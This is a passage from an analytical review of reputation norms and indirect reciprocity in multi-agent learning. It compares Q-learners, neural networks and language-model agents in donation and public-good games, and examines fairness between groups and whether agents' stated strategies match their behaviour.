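Stern judging between groups prevents this outcome, because a majority member who wants a bad label can earn one with a bad outsider only by helping them. Mirror discriminators in both groups therefore help each other, and payoffs stay equal. The other norms between groups lack this symmetry. Under image scoring and shunning, refusing to help an outsider always earns a bad label, so a majority of mirror discriminators would again help only its own members.

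This fits the table, where all three pairs that use stern judging within groups and another norm between them are less fair than stern judging alone. It also fits the shorter Smit and Santos paper, which reports that with image scoring between groups, learners often ended up in states where only the majority benefited. Smit and Santos conclude that learners need a strict norm to sustain fair cooperation. But shunning is at least as strict as stern judging in every case, and using it between groups lowered fairness to 0.73. Stern judging may protect the minority because it works equally well whichever label the population comes to reward.

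If that is right, an unfair norm can favour either group. With stern judging within groups and image scoring between them, the minority gets free help when the majority are discriminators but almost none when they are mirror discriminators. The norm does not determine which of these strategies a population learns.

Few individual runs would then have a fairness near the average of 0.54. If fair discrimination, cooperation within the majority and near-universal defection were equally common under stern judging and simple standing, cooperation would average about 55% and fairness about 0.6. These are close to the reported 61% and 0.54, but other mixtures could produce similar averages. A designer who saw only the averages might try to make a moderately unfair society a little fairer, when the problem was that some runs excluded the minority entirely and others treated it equally.

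Averages can also hide differences within one population. In their 2023 experiments, Smit and Santos tested a norm that used image scoring within groups and shunning between them. Majority agents helped bad members of their own group about half the time. The Q-tables showed that about half of these agents were close to discriminators, while the rest refused to help only bad outsiders.

The researchers describe this as a stable state that their usual search would have missed, because it assumes that all members of a group share one strategy. However, the differences between the agents' values for helping and refusing bad insiders were spread evenly around zero, so some agents' preferences might have been reversed if the researchers had read the tables a little earlier or later. Following each agent over time would show whether the majority contained two lasting types or one type that kept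 switching.

### When the cooperation rate is enough

A designer may reasonably care only about how often agents cooperate. If nobody joins or leaves the population and no one outside it uses the labels, mirror discriminators under stern judging earn the same payoffs as discriminators and refuse defectors just as reliably. Rejecting every population that had learned the mirror strategy might then mean discarding half of the successful ones because of label names that the agents never see.

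The case is weaker for unconditional cooperators, because the cooperation rate can improve as a population becomes easier to exploit. If discriminators gradually become unconditional cooperators, the rate rises from 97% to 99%, or from 88% to 94% with exploration at 0.1, while fewer agents remain who would refuse to help a defector. The population can tolerate many such changes, since the tipping point is a discriminator share of c/b, which is only a tenth at b = 10. But once discriminators fall below that share, there may be no visible sign of trouble before cooperation collapses.

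A change in the game can also cause such a drift. Peña and colleagues tested the leading eight norms in stag hunts as well as donation games. Four of the norms, including simple standing, label a player good for helping a bad partner. In a stag hunt, unconditional cooperators can invade under all four, because a good player's bad partner still cooperates and the best reply to cooperation is to cooperate. A discriminator who defects against that partner loses payoff without improving its reputation. Stern judging and the other three norms resist this invasion because they penalize players who cooperate with bad partners. A designer who plans to reuse trained agents in another game would want to know how the agents treat bad partners, even if the agents have rarely met any.

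Mirror discriminators also become a problem when populations mix. If a discriminator with a fixed strategy learned elsewhere joins a population of mirror discriminators under stern judging, it refuses to help nearly everyone, because nearly everyone has a bad label. Refusing earns it a good label, and mirror discriminators refuse to help agents with good labels. It earns less than 0.1 over a pair of turns, compared with 8.7 for the residents. An unconditional cooperator would earn about 8.5 whether the residents were discriminators or mirror discriminators, so helping everyone is a fairly safe policy for a newcomer that doesn't know the local convention. A person who took the labels at face value would avoid the agents that were cooperating.

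*When do stereotypes undermine indirect reciprocity?* examined discriminators under stern judging who could adjust how much they relied on group stereotypes. Stereotyping could persist even when it lowered cooperation. When the researchers made 20% of the population permanent defectors, cooperation fell further, but the long-run use of stereotypes stayed broadly the same. A designer therefore can't count on low cooperation to drive out discrimination between groups.

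The cooperation rate is least informative about fairness, because a small minority barely affects it. If the majority is 90% of the population, 81% of encounters are between its members, so the rate can be high even when the minority receives nothing. In Smit and Santos's experiments, agents learned to cooperate most, at 72%, under stern judging within groups and shunning between them, but the worse-off group earned 73% as much as the better-off group. A designer who chose by cooperation rate alone would have rejected stern judging for everyone, under which agents cooperated less but the worse-off group earned 91% as much.

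## Agents without a value table: neural networks and language models

Researchers can check whether a Q-learner has the intended strategy by listing the rows of its table. A neural network has no such table. It passes the agent's observations through layers of learned weights, and each weight affects the output in many situations, so researchers can't find the agent's treatment of a bad partner in any single weight. If reputation is a continuous score, they can't list the possible situations either. In richer games, cooperating takes a series of actions, such as walking somewhere and working for a while, and no single action in the series counts as helping.

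### The same game with a table and with a network

Orzan, Acar and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment*, trained deep Q-networks for their main experiments and used tabular Q-learning as a baseline. Two players each hold 4 coins and either invest them or keep them. The game multiplies the investments by f and splits the result equally, so investing costs a player 4 − 2f and gives the partner 2f. At f = 1.5 this is a donation game with b = 3 and c = 1. At f = 0.5 investing costs more than the partner gains, and at f = 3.5 investing benefits both players.

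Each population of ten agents learned all these games together. The tabular agents had separate rows for four values of f, while the networks received f as a number between 0.5 and 3.5. Without reputations, the tabular agents learned to defect at f = 1.5, but the networks cooperated 78% of the time. In half of the networks' training range, an agent does better by cooperating, and Orzan and colleagues suggest that these games influenced behaviour in the others. An update to a table changes one entry, whereas an update to a network at f = 3 can also change what the agent does at f = 1.5, so cooperation can spread from one game to another without reputations.

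With reputations and stern judging, the tabular agents quickly reached stable cooperation at f = 1.5 without seed agents. This is surprising because their benefit-to-cost ratio was only 3, while the ten learners in Anastassacos and colleagues' study hardly cooperated at a ratio of 5. Orzan and colleagues attribute the difference to a smaller gap between the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection. This explanation seems unlikely, since a smaller benefit also reduces what an agent gains from a good label.

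Two other differences look more important. The exploration rate was 0.01 instead of 0.1, and the same two agents played 200 rounds together before the program drew a new pair. A partner's label therefore usually reflected how it had just treated the agent now deciding whether to donate to it, which is closer to direct reciprocity than to indirect reciprocity.

The agents also saw only their partner's label. By the earlier calculation, the standard update can't credit a donation with the good label it earns. This still holds when the same pair keeps meeting, because the partner's next label depends on the partner's current action, not the agent's. The low exploration rate may explain the cooperation instead. An agent that rarely explores repeats its greedy action for most of the 200 rounds, so a defector collects most of its rewards while it already has a bad label, and its value for defecting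 falls.

Orzan and colleagues then made the agents unsure whether their interests aligned by adding noise with a standard deviation of 2 to the f that each agent observed. They used only networks for this part. The table shows how often the agents cooperated when the population had no seed agents.

| f | Cost of investing | Benefit to partner | f known | f uncertain | Uncertain, with reputation | Uncertain, with reputation and introspective reward |
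|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 1 | 0% | 9% | 22% | 30% |
| 1.0 | 2 | 2 | 2% | 12% | 25% | 37% |
| 1.5 | 1 | 3 | 78% | 16% | 33% | 49% |
| 3.5 | −3 | 7 | 98% | 40% | 65% | 83% |

Reputation restored part of the cooperation that uncertainty had removed. Because cooperation rose in all four games (though the increase at f = 0.5 was not statistically significant), the averages do not show whether the agents used labels to decide whom to help or became more willing to help anyone.

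When seed agents made up 30% of the population, cooperation rose from 33% to 41% at f = 1.5 but fell from 65% to 55% at f = 3.5. One possible reason for the drop is that the norm applied whenever f was at least 1, so it labeled agents bad for helping a bad partner even in games where helping benefited both.

### Changing only the partner's reputation

To find out whether a network uses reputations, a researcher can turn off its learning, change only the partner's reputation among the things it observes, and record how its action changes. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025) writes a strategy as two probabilities, the chance of cooperating with a good partner and the chance of cooperating with a bad one. In this notation, a discriminator is (1, 0) and an unconditional cooperator is (1, 1). If the test shows that a network's strategy is (0.7, 0.4), the difference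 of 0.3 measures its sensitivity to reputation.

Orzan and colleagues used networks with two inputs and four hidden units, which makes 22 weights if every unit has a bias term. It would be easy to run a trained network over the full range of f, once with a good partner and once with a bad one, to see in which games the partner's label affected its choice.

Lin and colleagues studied agents that choose how much to donate, and plotted the donation against the partner's reputation, which ran from 0 to 1. They placed one learner with two opponents. One opponent never donated, and the other donated more when both its own and its partner's reputations were high. Networks trained with LR2 or with TD3, a standard method for continuous actions, learned to donate almost nothing at any reputation. With Lin and colleagues' own method, the donation varied with the partner's reputation.

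Researchers need to know the best response before they can treat a flat curve as a failure to learn. Against most of the classical populations that Lin and colleagues considered, the best response is the same whatever the partner's reputation, and all the methods found it in those cases. For instance, if everybody else donates unconditionally, a self-interested agent should never donate.

An agent whose curve varies with reputation is not necessarily a discriminator. In a prisoner's dilemma against two opponents that used stern judging, the learner also exploited partners in good standing to get the highest payoff. A test that measured only the size of the change, not its direction, would miss this.

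The test shows that the reputation input affects the action in the situations tested, but not why. An agent that has learned that good labels bring help might respond the same way as one whose reward includes a bonus for helping reputable partners. A researcher could tell them apart by letting both continue learning among partners that ignore labels. The first should stop helping, because a good label no longer brings it help, while the second would still receive its bonus.

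Some situations that a researcher can set up also never occur in training, such as a partner that has a perfect reputation even though the agent has just seen it defect. With a value table, visit counts would show that the agent had never encountered this situation. A neural network's output for it changes whenever the network learns about similar situations, so the output can look like a learned response even though the agent has no experience of the situation.

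Memory makes it harder to isolate the effect of a partner's reputation score. Many networks carry information from one step to the next, and an agent that remembers its partner's earlier behaviour may ignore a new score. It would then appear insensitive to reputation even though it had formed its own opinion of the partner. Pairing the agent with strangers avoids this problem. Resetting its memory does too, but can create another situation that the agent never met in training.

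### Reputation in a river-cleaning game

In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups*, McKee, Hughes and colleagues (2021) studied cooperation that takes many steps. In their game, Clean Up, five players move around a small map with an orchard and a polluted river. Players earn one point for each apple they collect. Pollution slows and eventually stops apple growth, so somebody has to leave the orchard and clean the river. Everyone benefits from the cleaning, but the cleaner has less time to collect apples. Players can also spend points to fine one another.

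The agents' networks received an image of their surroundings and a running score of each player's recent cleaning. Each step of cleaning added 1 to a player's score, which then faded by 3% per step. The agents' reward was the points from the game plus a reputation term:

rᵢ = −α max(c̄ − c, 0) − β max(c − c̄, 0)

Here c is the agent's own score and c̄ is the group's average. α averaged about 2.7 and β about 0.18, so an agent lost 15 times as much for being below the group's average as for being above it by the same amount.

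McKee and colleagues trained 120 agents in an identifiable condition, where each agent received everyone's cleaning scores, and another 120 in an anonymous condition, where each agent received information only about nearby players' cleaning. They then ran the same comparison with 120 people in groups of five. In the identifiable condition, players had different colours and could see each other's contributions. In the anonymous condition, the other players all looked alike and people saw only their own contribution. Every group played seven episodes of about two minutes in each condition, and participants earned half a penny per point.

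| Average per episode | Agents, anonymous | Agents, identifiable | People, anonymous | People, identifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps of cleaning by the group | 299 | 422 | 337 | 396 |
| Points earned by the group | 339 | 604 | 982 | 1,227 |
| Turn-taking (0 to 1) | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Territoriality (0 to 1) | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.36 |

The agents' episodes were shorter and apples grew at a different rate, so the changes between conditions matter more than the totals. When they were identifiable, both agents and people cleaned more, took turns at the river more, and divided it into separate territories less. The model correctly predicted the direction of every change but overestimated the size of the changes. Identifiability increased cleaning by 41% among agents and 18% among people, and increased points by 78% and 25% respectively.

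The human experiment isolates the effect of identifiability better than the simulation does. The same people played in both conditions, and half of the groups started with each. On a seven-point scale, their concern about what others thought of their cleaning averaged 4.0 when they were identifiable and 1.8 when they were anonymous. Each agent was trained and tested in only one condition, so the simulation compares two populations with different experience. It doesn't measure how a trained agent would respond if its information about the others changed.

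A cleaner in this game also cannot choose whom to help, because the apples grow for everyone, so no agent could learn to be a discriminator. The agents' match with people is therefore limited to how much they cleaned and how they organized the cleaning. Identifiability could have worked partly through the fines, because a free rider is easier to fine when everyone can recognize it.

*Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) is a later account of the same experiment. It reports that the reputation term is small compared with the reward from apples once the agents are trained. It concludes that the term mainly nudges learning towards a region where agents can discover the benefits of cleaning.

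However, a penalty can also be small because agents avoid it. The published formulas imply that an agent that stays below average saves over 50 points in later penalties by cleaning for one more step, while an apple is worth one point. Either the agents seldom fell far below average, or the program scaled the penalty down in a way the formulas do not show. If the formulas are complete, the designers built in a strong reason to clean, and the agents did not need to learn that a good reputation would bring them anything from others.

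Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that all their agents know from the start that the group expects cleaning, so the norm is imposed. They claim that their model is the first to reproduce the effect of anonymity, but not that reputation must be what makes people cooperate in this game.

Hughes and colleagues propose that when a game has several stable outcomes, learners tend to reach the one that is easiest to learn. Their agents could have divided the river into territories instead of taking turns, but agents that start by moving at random almost never keep to separate parts of the river, so they have little chance to learn that this works. Turn-taking is easier to learn because a player in the orchard can easily learn that apples become scarce soon after a cleaner leaves the river. The same tendency would also help explain why learners in donation games often end up defecting when discrimination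 is equally stable.

### Strategies written in words

Language models, which are networks trained on large amounts of text, can state their strategies. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had them play a donation game over ten generations of 12 agents. Each agent started with 10 units and wrote a one-sentence strategy. In each of 12 rounds, donors decided how much to give, and recipients received twice that amount. No two agents met more than once. A donor saw what fraction of its units the recipient had given in its last turn as donor, what fraction the partner in that turn had given before that, and so on for up to three rounds.

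After each generation, the six agents with the most resources survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own. The models' weights never changed, so this was selection among written strategies rather than reinforcement learning. As in the older evolutionary models, a newcomer could adopt a whole strategy at once.

Vallinder and Hughes tested three models from 2024, with five runs of each. Donations rose substantially over the generations only with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and only in three of its five runs. They rose little with Gemini 1.5 Flash and fell with GPT-4o. In Claude's three successful runs, average donations in the first generation were between 50% and 54%, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. This suggests a tipping point like the one among Q-learners, although five runs are too few to locate it.

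In another version, donors could punish a recipient by spending some of their own resources to reduce the recipient's. Gemini agents did this in 14% of encounters and ended up much poorer. Claude agents ended up richer than without the option, but they used it in only 0.06% of encounters, or about four times across all five runs. So few punishments are very unlikely to have caused the improvement directly. Mentioning punishment in the instructions may have changed the agents' behaviour, or the difference may be chance variation between runs.

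The written strategies can be tested much as a network can. One Claude strategy from the tenth generation, which Vallinder and Hughes selected at random, takes a weighted average of the three donations the donor can see, with 76% of the weight on the recipient's own donation. It then adds 19 percentage points and caps the result at 89%. A harsher formula applies to recipients who gave less than 24%. If the two earlier donations were both 50%, a recipient who gave 50% would get 69% of the donor's resources, while one who gave nothing would get 25%.

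The strategy therefore rewards generosity, but it doesn't excuse a justified refusal. Suppose a recipient gave only 30% and the earliest donation in the chain was 50%. Under the formula, the recipient gets about 60% if its previous partner had donated 80%, but only 44% if that partner had donated nothing. Under stern judging or simple standing, the partner's stinginess would excuse the low donation. Vallinder and Hughes chose what donors could see so that a norm of justified punishment could emerge, but this strategy penalizes recipients for having had a stingy partner.

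When they showed donors only the recipient's last donation, cooperation grew less with Claude and not at all with Gemini. They suggest that the longer history either allowed more complex norms or gave agents more information about how generous the population was. The formula above fits the second explanation, because it treats all three donations as signs of generosity.

### Whether a stated strategy is better evidence

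Unlike a Q-table, a sentence can cover situations the agent has never met. But experience may not have shaped every part of it. The same Claude strategy includes a rule to give 7 points more in the last 14% of rounds, but Vallinder and Hughes note that agents do not know how many rounds remain, so the rule never takes effect. Selection can't remove it because it never affects anyone's resources.

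A Q-table is also more closely tied to behaviour than a language model's stated strategy is, because its values directly determine the greedy action. A language model receives its strategy in its instructions before each donation, but it may make an arithmetic mistake or give too much weight to another part of the instructions. The stated strategy may also reflect material about donation games in the model's training data. Vallinder and Hughes warn that such games may be more common in one model's training data than in another's.

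Words are even less reliable evidence when other agents can read them. In the gossip game of *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), language models are told to maximize their own long-run reward, and recipients write about donors in a public log. These messages can influence later donations, so a recipient has a reason to write whatever brings it the most reward, even if it is inaccurate.

Training language models with reinforcement learning in a donation game with reputations would show whether their words and actions become less consistent as rewards change their behaviour. No such study seems to have appeared by October 2026. *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (2025) builds its reputation system entirely through prompts.

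The closest work is *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), which used reinforcement learning to train a fairly small model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, in repeated two-player dilemmas. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents trained with its Advantage Alignment method cooperated with copies of themselves and with an opponent that always cooperated, and defected against one that always defected. The experiment tests actions instead of stated intentions, but the agents didn't need reputations because they could respond to how their partner had treated them.

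In a donation game, a researcher could compare each donation with the amount that the written strategy prescribes. A stronger test would change only one clause of the instructions, such as the weight on the recipient's last donation. If donations did not change as the new clause required, the original clause would be poor evidence of how the agent decides, even if it had matched the agent's earlier behaviour.
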